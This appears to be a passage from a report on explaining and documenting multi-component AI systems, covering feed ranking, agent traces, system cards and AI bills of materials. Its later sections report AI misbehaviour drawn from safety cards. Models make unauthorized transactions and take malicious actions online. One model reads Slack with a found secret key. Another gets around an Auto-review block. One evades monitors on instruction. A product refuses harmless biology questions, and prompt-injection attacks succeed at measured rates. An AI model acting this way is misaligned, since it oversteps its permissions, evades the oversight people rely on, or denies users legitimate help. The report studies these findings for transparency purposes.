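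The remaining difficulty is that some components belong to other companies. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem formally, using the example of a hiring tool that relies on other firms' services to process résumés and recommendation letters. The tool's developer must explain each decision but can't probe the suppliers' models freely, because one LIME explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries and the suppliers charge for them. So each supplier explains its own model, and the developer combines the explanations using the chain rule from calculus, multiplying an input's effect on a supplier's output by that output's effect on the final decision.

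The feed's formula shows how errors can grow in the process. A small change to a post changes its score by the change in P(like), plus three times the change in P(comment), minus ten times the change in P(hide). If an outside supplier provided the hide-predictor and explained it slightly wrongly, the error would be ten times as large in the explanation of the score. Another company that built on the score could multiply the error again. Hopkins and colleagues proved an upper bound on the expected squared error for a single chain of models. The bound contains a constant raised to the power *d* − 1, where *d* is the number of models, so it grows exponentially with the length of the chain when the constant is greater than one. They also showed that the bound is tight, meaning errors can grow this fast.

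They then simulated supply chains as trees of small neural networks, using artificial data with 12 features. In each of 50 trials, they took 100 inputs and compared the explanation assembled from the parts with a LIME explanation of the whole. The two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions as the trees became deeper and wider. Someone who followed the assembled explanation to reverse a rejection would also have had to change more about their application. Because the networks and data were artificial, the simulation shows that the problem exists but not how large it is in real hiring tools. It may understate the problem, because every simulated supplier explained its model honestly and as well as it could.

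### Why weights and rules are insufficient too

Now suppose the company publishes everything except the workings of its models. The author of post A can see the formula, the weights, the rules and the post's three predictions. The 0.20 for likes and the 0.20 penalty for hides cancel out, so the whole score of 0.30 comes from the predicted chance of a comment. If P(comment) had been 0.08 instead of 0.10, post A would have scored 0.24 and post B would have come first. Explaining the order therefore requires knowing why the model predicted 0.10, which the published material does not cover.

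The formula and rules would be the same if the prediction had been 0.08, so they can't explain why it wasn't. A model card or datasheet for the comment-predictor would narrow the possibilities, but it wouldn't explain the prediction for the one post the author is asking about.

A system diagram can also omit faults that examining the model would reveal. Creel recounts how Google researchers generated pictures of the features an image-recognition network used to identify dumbbells. Many of the pictures included arms, probably because few or none of the network's training images showed a dumbbell without someone lifting it. A complete diagram of a product built on this network would show where image recognition takes place, but not that the network associated arms with dumbbells.

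Model explanations also have limits. When LIME explains a diagnosis of flu by listing "sneeze, headache, no fatigue", the list describes how the model behaves for patients similar to the one diagnosed. Creel points out that the model itself never produces such a list. An explanation of the 0.10 would probably be a similar approximation.

Some problems can be understood only by examining both the model and the system around it. Lipton describes a model for predicting the risk of death from pneumonia that assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Finding this pattern requires examining the model, since the hospital's procedures alone would give no reason to worry. But someone who knew only the model might conclude that asthma protects people, when in fact these patients died less often because the hospital treated them more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide who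 needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk.

Explaining both the model and the system still doesn't establish whether a comment *should* count as much as three likes, which is a question of justification, or why users hide some groups' posts more often, which calls for a socio-structural explanation.

### Explaining pipelines and agents as wholes

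Methods for explaining whole systems are at an early stage. In 2025, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* still described system-level explanation as an opportunity for a new field.

One approach is to explain the components in the order they run. *Towards LLM-generated explanations for Component-based Knowledge Graph Question Answering Systems* (2025) does this for systems that answer questions by passing them through a series of components. A language model describes each component's input and output so that an expert can follow the process step by step. Applied to the feed, this would cover both the predictors and the formula, which model explanations don't do. But feeds have many components nested inside other components, and the paper leaves explaining those to future work.

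Explanations of components can also differ greatly in quality. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) assesses a taxi-planning system with three modules. One learns which goals to pursue, a conventional planner works out how to reach them, and a deep-learning module carries out the actions. The planner records enough information for highly reliable explanations, while the deep-learning module provides none. The paper recommends a single scoresheet with notes on which answers apply to which module, or separate sheets if that becomes cluttered. Either is better than an average score, which would hide the deep-learning module's lack of explanations.

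Most of the newest work concerns AI agents, which are systems in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as a web search or a database query, and receives the result. The record of these steps is the agent's execution trace. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared explanations based on such traces with SHAP, a standard method that divides a prediction among the input features. They ran one agent on 50 airline customer-service tasks and another on 33 web-research tasks. GPT-5 then checked each trace for six kinds of fault, without being told whether the run had succeeded.

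On the airline tasks, the fault most closely associated with failure was losing track of the state of the task, for example by working from an outdated constraint. It appeared in 53 percent of failed runs and 19 percent of successful ones. Runs with this fault succeeded 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 73.5 percent for runs without it. Incorrect tool use, however, was more common in successful runs than in failed ones. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that such errors are often minor and recoverable.

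These percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, but the paper's overall results list 22 failures and 28 successes. With so few runs and six faults to compare, some of the difference could be due to chance. The web tasks provide even weaker evidence, since only two of the 33 runs succeeded. Both agents also used language models from 2025, so current agents may fail in other ways.

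To test SHAP, Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no values, one per fault, and trained a simple model to predict success from them. SHAP ranked the faults sensibly, with failure to follow the user's intent first and losing track of the state second, but it could not show where a particular run went wrong. Their design made this limitation inevitable, because the six values don't record when a fault occurred and SHAP was explaining the simple model, not the agent. The experiment shows that a summary of many runs can't replace the record of one, just as a global explanation of the like-predictor can't replace the log of a single post.

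However, a trace is hard to use as an explanation because it can be extremely long. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that converts a trace into a structured report and then into a short narrative for ordinary users. The method first splits the user's request into separate requirements. At each step, it records whether the agent acted as if a requirement was settled, whether the agent's own text contained evidence for this, and whether a tool or other outside source had returned any. Each of the eight possible combinations has a label, such as "ungrounded" when the agent treated a requirement as settled without any evidence in the trace.

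A language model proposes these entries and must point to the part of the trace that supports each one. Ordinary software checks these pointers, discards entries that fail the check, and assigns the labels. In a separate call, the language model writes the narrative, with instructions to use only what is in the report.

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces from agents answering questions that required several steps of research. It produced a report and a narrative every time. A language model asked to explain the raw traces failed in 99 cases, or 18.1 percent, even with 20 attempts for each. Some of those failures occurred because the longest traces exceeded the amount of text the model could accept, so the comparison of quality is more informative. On a sample of 32 traces, human raters and a language model acting as judge both rated the method's narratives as more faithful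 and more complete than those written directly from the trace.

The reverse argument applies to this method. The method can show that an agent ignored a search result, but not why the language model inside it did so, just as a log of the feed records the 0.10 but not its cause. It also accepts the agent's own text as evidence. If an agent writes in its notes that a flight is refundable and no tool confirmed this, the label is "self grounded", which counts as agreement between behavior and evidence. Chaduvula and colleagues warn that such text can differ from what drove the agent's behavior. A customer who wants to know why an airline's agent refused a refund can't use the method unless the airline provides the trace.

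## System cards as a way to document a system of many models

An execution trace records one run of a system. A *system card* describes the arrangement behind every run, including any formula, rules and reviewers. Meta introduced the format in 2022. (Gursoy and Kakadiaris gave the same name to an audit scorecard, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use it for safety reports on language models.)

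### Meta's 2022 proposal

Procope and colleagues proposed a card that readers explore from the top down. The first page briefly describes the system and its purpose, names the card's authors and current version, and shows the components in a diagram. Software engineers have standard diagrams for ordinary programs, but machine-learning systems had none, and existing tools mostly drew the inside of a single model. The paper's diagram shows an imaginary content-ranking system in which separate components process a post's text, images and video before their results are combined in a final ranking.

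The first page links each model to its model card, and each part that is not machine-learned, such as human review, to a summary of its performance. In the feed, clicking the comment-predictor would open its results for different groups of users, and clicking the reviewers might show how often they overrule the classifier.

The card can also include a walkthrough that follows one real input through the system step by step. Readers may be able to alter the input and see how the response changes. For example, they could delete the question at the end of post A and see the predicted chance of a comment fall, followed by the post's score and position. LIME also alters inputs, but it uses only the final output. A walkthrough shows the intermediate results too, so readers can see which component made the difference. They could not see the effect of a different comment weight unless the card also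 let them change the weights.

### The Instagram pilot and the 22 cards

In February 2022, Meta released a prototype system card for Instagram's feed ranking, which orders the posts a person has not yet seen from accounts they follow. Instagram already had model cards, but Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains that the company wanted more because different systems can use the same model for different purposes. One system may use an image classifier's predictions about what is in a picture to flag harmful content, while another may use them to find posts that someone might enjoy. The outside experts Meta consulted cared about how a product uses a model's output, what policy action follows, and how this affects different groups of people.

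The pilot kept the interactive part of the proposal. Popular Science's *Meta’s new ‘system cards’ make Instagram’s AI algorithm a little less mysterious* describes an exercise in which members of the public could follow a hypothetical user profile through the system's components. The pilot also covered people and hand-written rules. Readers learned that third-party fact-checkers demote posts containing misinformation and that the feed should show no more than three posts in a row from one account.

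In June 2023, Meta published 22 system cards, 14 for Facebook and 8 for Instagram, covering services such as feeds, search, notifications and suggested accounts. According to Meta's *Introducing 22 system cards that explain how AI powers experiences* (2023), every card has four sections: an overview, the steps the system follows, the user controls, and the main predictions behind the ranking. The systems' models use thousands of inputs, called *signals*, such as how often a person has liked an author's posts. Meta had heard from users and experts that too much technical detail can make a system harder to understand, so each card covers only the ten most important prediction models.

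Readers who wanted more detail could consult separate lists of signals. Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* that these lists covered the vast majority of signals used to rank posts from a person's own network on Facebook. The lists also show how often the ranking tends to use each signal.

The published cards are for a narrower audience than the 2022 proposal, which was also meant for model developers and reviewers. They add a section on controls, which is useful to people who want to see fewer posts of a certain kind. The published cards are less useful to engineers and regulators than the original design.

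### The current Instagram Feed card

Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, the current system card for the main Instagram feed, is dated June 29, 2026 and describes four steps. The system first gathers posts from the accounts a person follows and removes those that break the rules. A lightweight model then selects about 700 posts, and other models make predictions about them. Finally, the system calculates a relevance score for about 500 posts and sorts them by that score.

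| Element of the 2022 proposal | Instagram Feed card, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Description and purpose | Present |
| Authors and current version | A date, but no authors or version number |
| Overview of how the components connect | Four numbered steps |
| Links to model cards | None in the text, which lists ten predictions and their signals instead |
| Performance of parts that are not machine-learned | No figures, and no mention of human reviewers |
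| Walkthrough with an input the reader can alter | No worked example in the text |

The card contains no formula and no weights for the relevance score. If Instagram cut the weight of one prediction to a third, as the operator of the imaginary feed did with comments, every sentence on the card could stay the same. The current card is also vaguer than the pilot. It replaces the limit of three posts in a row with a statement that the system tries to provide "a balanced mix of content types", and the mention of fact-checkers with "certain integrity processes".

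Two details suggest that the card is oversimplified. According to the card, the system ranks only posts from followed accounts, and another system supplies suggested posts. Yet six of the ten predictions use "whether the post is a recommended post" as a signal, which would be pointless if no recommended posts reached these models. Perhaps the two systems share models, but a system card should explain such a connection. The card also lists whether a person turns the sound on as a signal for predicting that same action. Nobody can know this before the video is shown, so the signal must refer to past behavior or to training data, but the card doesn't specify which.

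There is another gap between the cards. People who open Instagram see a mixture of posts from accounts they follow, suggestions and advertisements. The Feed card refers readers elsewhere for an explanation of suggestions and does not explain how the app decides how many of each to show.

The list of predictions still indicates what Meta wants from the feed, which even a perfect diagram of the components could have left out. One prediction estimates how likely the first post is to keep a person spending time in the feed during the session. Platformer's *Meta's Nick Clegg on how AI is reshaping the feed* observed that the earlier version of the cards showed how Meta works to keep people in its apps for long periods.

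### Manual effort and outdated cards

Procope and colleagues expected system cards to take a lot of work, because people had to draw the diagram and build the walkthrough by hand, and needed enough expertise to simplify technical material without making it false. They proposed automation, following tools that already helped to produce model cards, FactSheets and online demonstrations of models. By 2023, Meta had internal tools that analyzed each model's impact on its system, but engineers still had to help turn the results into words.

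Every change to a system can also make its card wrong. Meta noted in 2022 that a single card may not fit every reader, because it constantly tests new features on some of its users. It suggested time stamps as a partial remedy, and the Feed card now has one. Meta has revised the text since 2023, when Platformer found a prediction of whether a person would spend more than 15 seconds in the session. The 2026 card has one about spending more than 10 seconds on the first post. But readers can't tell from the date of the last edit what Meta changed, or whether the system has changed since.

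Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), at the software company Red Hat, proposed a more thorough solution in *Blueprints of Trust*. Their Hazard-Aware System Card is a file that software produces each time engineers build a new release. A JSON schema, a machine-readable list of required fields and the kind of value each may hold, defines its contents. The process works as follows:

1. Scripts collect model versions and test results from the company's model registry, safety settings from configuration files, and known problems from the issue tracker.
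2. Software checks the collected record against the schema.
3. It signs the record, so that later tampering is detectable, and labels it with the release number.
4. It converts the record into a web page for human readers.

Other software can then act on the card. For example, a company could automatically block a release if its card lists a hazard without recording whether anyone has dealt with it. Two successive cards are also easy to compare, which would not be possible from their dates alone.

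The card has three essential parts. A blueprint covers the architecture, data flow, models and intended use. A hazard analysis lists possible harms, how likely they are, and the safeguards against them. A record of fixes lists the security and safety problems resolved in the current release. Each safety hazard gets an identifier such as ASH-2025-0023, modeled on the CVE numbers that security specialists use as shared names for software flaws.

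Sidhpurwala and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary health chatbot. Users discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by framing questions around celebrity wellness trends. The company gives the problem a number, makes a separate safety-checking model more sensitive to such questions, and adds an instruction to the chatbot to defer to medical professionals. It then updates the system card from version 1.2 to 1.3, adding an entry that names the hazard and the components affected. A model card for the chatbot's language model would not have needed an update, because the fix left that model unchanged.

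The identifiers are the weakest part of the plan. No central body issues them, so Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest that each developer number its own hazards for now. They admit that this could produce overlapping numbers and confusion, which would defeat the purpose of a common identifier.

### AI Cards and bills of materials

A hazard-aware card follows a system from release to release. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on what people use a system for. Each card describes one intended use, because the risks of the same software depend on who uses it and on whom they use it. The cards summarize the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act, which had been adopted but not yet published in its final form, would require for high-risk systems.

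The visual version has nine sections: general information, intended use, key components, data processing, human involvement, risk profile, quality, planned changes, and regulations and certification. The human involvement section is unusually detailed. It records whether the people who use the output and the people affected by it know about the system, and whether they can opt out of, challenge, correct or reverse a result. For each component, the card gives the name and version and relies on model cards and datasheets for everything else.

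Each card also has a machine-readable version. It uses an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary that defines terms and the relations between them, so that programs from different companies interpret an entry the same way. A regulator could then search thousands of cards for systems with no safeguard against discrimination. This version can also hold details that the visual one leaves out. In the worked example, an imaginary exam-monitoring system analyzes a student's face and passes the results to a second model, which alerts an instructor to suspicious behavior. The risks include instructors trusting the alerts too much and more false alarms for students who wear glasses.

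A *bill of materials* has a more modest aim, which is to list the parts of a product. Manufacturers have long used them, and software companies adopted the idea so that they could quickly find every program containing a faulty component. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to the list. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group with 92 participants extended SPDX, one of the two main formats for such lists. The group considered 103 possible fields and chose 36, giving priority to information that real projects were likely to have.

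The group postponed fields for configuration and deployment because this information was hard to capture, although practitioners had asked for both in interviews. This is a serious omission for a ranking system because the weights in its formula are part of its configuration.

*SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026) goes further toward describing whole systems. It sorts information into seven clusters: the record itself, the system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security, and performance indicators. The system cluster has one field for components and another for the flow of data between them, including exchanges with outside services and between AI agents. But the guidelines are not mandatory, and a company may fill in the data-flow field with only a link.

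People are harder to document in a bill of materials than other components. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) includes a category for human and organizational components, but the category covers the roles of developers, domain experts and ethics boards. A content moderator's role is different because the moderator's decisions are part of the system's output.

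A list of parts also becomes less informative when the parts keep changing. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) points out that modern systems draw on outside data and tools as they run, and that an agent may exist only for a single task. A bill of materials can show such a system's parts, but it cannot fully show the system's state or behavior at a given moment. Creel would call that missing knowledge run transparency.

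### Security and gaming

A good explanation of a ranking system also helps people exploit it. If a feed's operator announces that a comment counts as much as three likes, some people will write posts designed to attract comments. If it publishes the signals its spam classifier uses, spammers will learn to avoid them.

Meta therefore treats ranking and enforcement differently. Clegg released most of the signals used to rank posts from a person's network, but only examples of the signals that identify harmful content, because a full list could help people get around the company's defenses. This distinction makes sense, but it doesn't explain why the Feed card omits the weights, which belong to ranking. Meta gave a broader reason in its 2022 announcement, saying it wanted to explain principles "rather than offer a playbook on what's to succeed". In none of these statements does Meta estimate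 how much gaming a particular disclosure would cause, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the secrecy is necessary.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues turn Procope and colleagues' idea of giving different readers different access into a rule they call "open design and closed exploit details". The public would see the architecture, the evaluation methods and the general nature of each hazard, while only trusted recipients would see exact filter thresholds and successful attack prompts. The software that generates the card can produce an internal and a public version from the same data.

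They support the rule with the history of open-source software. Critics warned that publishing code would help attackers, but openness, they say, brought more scrutiny and faster repairs, and left software more secure overall. The comparison suits the health chatbot, because the company can repair the fault and then describe it safely. It is weaker for a ranking formula, because a weight of 3 on comments is not a fault to be repaired, and people can exploit it for as long as it is in use. But creators can discover by trial and error that comments help, so secrecy may mostly disadvantage those without the time to experiment.

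The company also decides who sees which level of detail. Neither proposal explains how a researcher or an affected user could contest a decision to keep something in the internal version.

### A short record for the ranking service

The following record for the imaginary feed combines these formats. The names of the system and its components, the version and the data flow correspond to fields in the G7 guidelines, and the hazard and the list of changes follow the Hazard-Aware System Card. The summary of human review comes from the 2022 proposal. Friedman and Leiserson recommend stating what a company does not know about its system, so the record has a row for that. The row for weights is an addition, because a formula that nobody trained does not fit well in the fields for models, datasets and software.

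| Field | Entry | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Name and purpose | Home feed: orders posts for each person who opens the app | Everyone |
| Version | 3.8, March 10, 2026 | Everyone |
| Components | Predictors of likes, comments and hides; rule-breaking classifier; score formula; rule against consecutive posts from one account; human reviewers | Everyone |
| Data flow | Posts go to the predictors, then the formula, the classifier's penalties and removals, the rule on consecutive posts, and the screen. Flagged posts also go to reviewers. | Everyone |
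| Weights | Like 1, comment 1, hide −10 | Auditors |
| Linked documents | Four model cards; datasheet for the record of likes, comments and hides | Everyone |
| Human review | Reviewers reverse 8 percent of the classifier's removals | Everyone |
| Known hazard | ASH-2026-0007: groups agree to hide an account's posts in order to push them down | Everyone; details of the defense for auditors only |
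| Unknown | Training data of the hide-predictor, which an outside supplier built | Everyone |
| Change since 3.7 | Comments count for less, to discourage posts that fish for them | Everyone; exact figures for auditors only |

Post A's author can see from the last row that the post fell on Tuesday because the company reduced the importance of comments that day. The author doesn't need the exact weights to understand this, but an auditor would need them to recalculate the scores.

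The rows also differ in how easily a company could automate them. Software can copy the version, the weights and the list of models from the running system. But a person has to write down why a weight changed, because software can't recover an unrecorded reason later.

### Evidence of adoption

Among these documents, only Meta's cards have a clear public record of continued use. The company published 22 of them and was still updating at least one three years later. Meta's *System cards* lists further cards on image generation and social commerce. This record shows that a large company can maintain simplified cards, but not that the full 2022 design is practical, since the current Feed card lacks several of that design's elements.

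AI Cards and the Hazard-Aware System Card are at a much earlier stage. Red Hat's team published sample code and a schema, but its worked example is imaginary, as is the exam-monitoring system used to illustrate AI Cards. Golpayegani and colleagues surveyed 23 master's students in law and data protection, about 30 percent of whom held notable positions in public bodies, industry or non-profit organizations. Just after a presentation on AI Cards, the students rated how usable they expected the cards to be, and the average score was 66.3 out of 100. Four of them saw no value in the cards for communicating with the public. Golpayegani and colleagues left adoption to be assessed over time.

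Bills of materials have more institutional support. SPDX released its AI fields in April 2024, and a large multinational software company tried them that summer. Its team found that the fields could supply everything in the company's internal ethics and legal checklists and 60 percent of the contents of its existing model cards. For models from other developers, software could fill in only 40 percent of the fields. The trial tested whether the format was suitable, not whether the company went on to use it.

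Routine use still seems rare. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes adoption as limited and attributes this to low awareness, immature tools and the work of keeping records current. Friedman and Leiserson, writing in June 2026, called practical implementation "nascent" and found no broad agreement on the minimum a bill should contain. They knew of more than one major contractor that claimed to keep such records internally. Internal records may help the contractors manage their own risks, but they do not inform customers or the public.

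The largest study of these documents, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (2026), measures their completeness rather than their adoption. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman used an open-source tool to generate bills for 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100. Every bill had all the fields that the format requires, such as a serial number, but on average the bills contained only 19.51 percent of the material that should come from model cards. Only 38,542 bills named any datasets, and only 211 contained a meaningful description of the model instead of a placeholder.

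The tool itself may have caused some of these gaps. Nearly every model scored exactly 40 percent for metadata, which suggests that the tool filled in the same two of five fields each time, whatever the developer had written. The score also counts a field as filled whether or not its entry is true. Even so, the perfect score for required fields and the low score for model-card material fit the limits of automated cards, since software can easily generate a serial number for a model but cannot report limitations that the developer never wrote down.

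## What developers disclose about products built on large language models

A bill of materials can name the language model inside a chatbot, but much of the chatbot's behavior depends on other components that control what text reaches the model and what happens to the text it produces. Sidhpurwala and colleagues repeat a common comparison of the model to an engine, which "can't go anywhere" without a chassis, wheels and steering.

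### The parts of a chatbot

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to find a cheaper train ticket and buy it. A typical product handles the request roughly as follows:

1. Software combines the request with a *system prompt*, which contains the deployer's standing instructions, and with anything useful from the product's *memory* of earlier conversations.
2. A *router* picks one of several models to answer.
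3. A safety filter, usually a classifier, checks whether the request is acceptable.
4. The model writes either a reply or a call to a *tool*, such as a web search or a payment service. Ordinary software carries out the call and gives the model the result. *Retrieval*, which means fetching relevant documents for the model to read, works in much the same way.
5. The model continues until it has an answer, which another filter may check.
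6. A *monitor*, often a second language model, reads the record of the session and looks for misuse or misbehavior.

The order varies, and a simple chatbot may have only the model and a system prompt. The components may have different owners. For example, a travel company could rent the model and its filters from OpenAI but write its own system prompt and connect its own payment service.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes some real components of this kind. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the Auto-review feature has a second model check certain commands before they run outside a closed-off workspace. Another feature, "safety context", combines warning signs from separate conversations. A monitor covers every session in which Astra uses tools. When OpenAI's own staff use Astra, the monitor can page employees who can stop the work, so people are components here, as the reviewers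 are in the feed.

### One model in different products

Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two products, but its *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one large language model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, explains that Fable is Mythos with classifiers added.

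Writing about the previous pair of products in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions caused Fable 5 to hand the conversation to an earlier model, Opus 4.8. A student with a harmless question about viruses could therefore pay for Fable 5 and get an answer from Opus 4.8.

OpenAI measured the effect of a much smaller difference, whether a model has a *confirmation policy*. This policy is a set of instructions on when to stop and ask for the user's approval, for example before a purchase, and users get it by default. OpenAI placed several models in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software. It gave them tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and ran the tasks with and without the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol is the model OpenAI compares with Astra throughout the card.

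| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaks of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy, a few paragraphs of instructions, cut Sol's overall rate by more than half and its unauthorized transactions by four-fifths. It made little difference to Astra, which OpenAI had trained to be careful with consequential actions. GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly worse than Sol without the policy (19.7 percent against 18.8) and slightly better with it (7.2 percent against 8.0). This reversal may be due to chance, since the gaps are small and the published figures have no error margins, but the large fall for both models is hard to attribute to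 chance. OpenAI designed the tasks to cause trouble, so the percentages do not estimate how often such problems occur in ordinary use.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that instructions could also strongly affect what Astra did. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by submitting harmful code to a software project under a false identity. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this influenced its actions.

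A failure rate for "Astra" or "Sol" therefore applies to a model together with a particular set of instructions. The travel company in the earlier example would need to check whether its own system prompt contains a similar confirmation policy before using OpenAI's figures.

### How "system card" came to mean a safety report

Procope and colleagues at Meta wanted a system card to show how components fit together. OpenAI called its 2023 report on GPT-4 a system card, and later used the name for its reports on GPT-4o and o1. Anthropic adopted it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi examines these cards as documents in which companies justify releasing a model, a purpose quite different from describing the system around it.

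Political commitments also covered models rather than products. According to Fortune (2025), Google and other leading AI companies pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports for all major public releases of models more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to cover safety evaluations and significant limitations in performance. A company could keep this promise without describing any product. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without such a report in 2025, Fortune called the missing document "also known as a 'system card' or 'model card'", treating the two names as equivalent.

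By 2025, "system card" was used in both its older and newer meanings. Sidhpurwala and colleagues list OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards, which concentrate on capabilities, risks and safety tests, alongside Meta's 22 cards on feeds and search. They also cite Microsoft's Transparency Notes for its Copilot products, which cover the data a product uses, its safety boundaries, how it can fail, and the controls available to deployers. These notes are closer to Meta's original idea than most documents now called system cards are.

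xAI's documents show how little the name now signifies. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) assesses the risks of malicious use and loss of control. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses the same two kinds of risk, and its introduction still refers to "this model card". The subject of the newer document has become more like a system, since Grok 4.20 has multi-agent capabilities and customers can use it in more than one mode, but the change of title doesn't depend on that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview states plainly that it describes "a large language model".

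The documents have also grown longer. Mitchell and colleagues proposed a model card of one or two pages, while Mowshowitz counted 319 pages in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Most of the added length is evaluations of what the model can do and how it tends to behave. These evaluations often contain information about a product, but readers have to collect it from sections on other subjects.

Google still uses the older name, "model card", and publishes a separate safety report. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index page, defines a model card as a simple, structured overview of how a model "was designed and evaluated", and lists one for Gemini 4 Argon dated October 13, 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and covers weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation, loss of control and alignment, roughly the same topics as an OpenAI or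 Anthropic system card.

### Recent documents under the ISO headings

The comparison below uses ISO/IEC's system-level headings to show how much these documents reveal about products. The companies do not organize their documents this way, so the placement of items is an interpretation, and another reader might place some differently. The entries for the Argon report list the subjects of its sections but do not rate their content.

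| ISO/IEC heading | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card | Google's Gemini documents |
|---|---|---|
| Intended and precluded uses | Tests with requests that OpenAI's policies disallow | Gemini 3.7 Flash card: coding, video reasoning, agentic and enterprise work |
| System decomposition | Filters, prompts, monitors and Auto-review, described alongside the tests that concern them | Argon report: safeguards that act during use |
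| Logging | Monitor receives inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs | Argon report: monitoring and prevention |
| Access to internal elements | Outside testers could read the model's reasoning for two days | Argon report: independent external testing |
| Verification and validation | Company tests, many without production safeguards, and tests by outside organizations | Argon report: dangerous capabilities, coverage of safeguards, resistance to attack |
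| Measurements while running | Simulated reruns of past coding tasks, and monitoring after launch | Argon report: monitoring after launch and action against accounts |

The first row shows how broadly a developer can define a model's purpose. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* lists users, developers and enterprises as its audience, which includes almost everyone. The limitations it lists are also general, such as hallucinations and occasional slowness. A company that builds a medical chatbot on the model would itself have to define the chatbot's uses and limits. Anthropic's September card is more specific about products, because it distinguishes Fable from Mythos by which tasks the safeguards prevent.

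Much of the GPT-6 Astra card describes the model alone. OpenAI tested the model's responses to harmful requests without system-level safeguards "to ensure the model's underlying behavior meets our safety bar". This is a sensible engineering choice, because the model's own behavior matters when a filter fails. OpenAI also left out the safeguards when it tested *jailbreaks*, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, and it notes that these results measure only one layer of protection. Its deception tests omitted the standard system prompt that OpenAI uses in all its own products to discourage deception. ChatGPT users should therefore encounter less deception than the results suggest, but customers of another company that uses Astra without that prompt might not.

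Other parts of the card describe something closer to a product. OpenAI tested behavior toward users under 18 with its protections for teenagers in place. It also had Sol and Astra each redo the last step of 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, using the real product's software and system prompt. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. In one case, a user had asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra found a running service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages.

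This comparison covers more of the system than a test of the model alone, but a language model simulated the tools' responses. When a judge model was shown a real session and a simulated one, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. OpenAI cautions that employees' coding tasks differ from outside customers' work, and treats the results mainly as evidence about risk inside the company.

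A few tests examine how components interact. In one, OpenAI recorded what the model did after Auto-review blocked an action. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command. In 0.3 percent, it exploited gaps in a badly configured Auto-review. Astra made no such attempt. OpenAI also reports in the card that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehavior than Sol's did, and that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. A diagram showing a monitor attached to the model would be accurate but, without these findings, too reassuring.

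In several places, readers cannot tell which system a result describes. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra against malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other outside content. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in an estimated 8.5 percent of scenarios against Astra, compared with 27.0 percent against Sol. The Astra result is for a "safeguards-enabled" version, but the passage does not list the safeguards or state whether Sol had them too. Some of the improvement could come from the safeguards instead of the model.

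A model's name may also cover several versions. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at launch. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states that Google may update the card as it improves or revises the model. A customer who reads a card in March and uses the product in June would need a reliable version number, or a test of which model the service is running, to know whether the card's results still apply.

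The subject of a card can also change after publication. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, and on September 29 it added an appendix about dots, a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. The card now covers both a model and a product that contains it, so readers have to check which one each test concerns.

### The AI Agent Index

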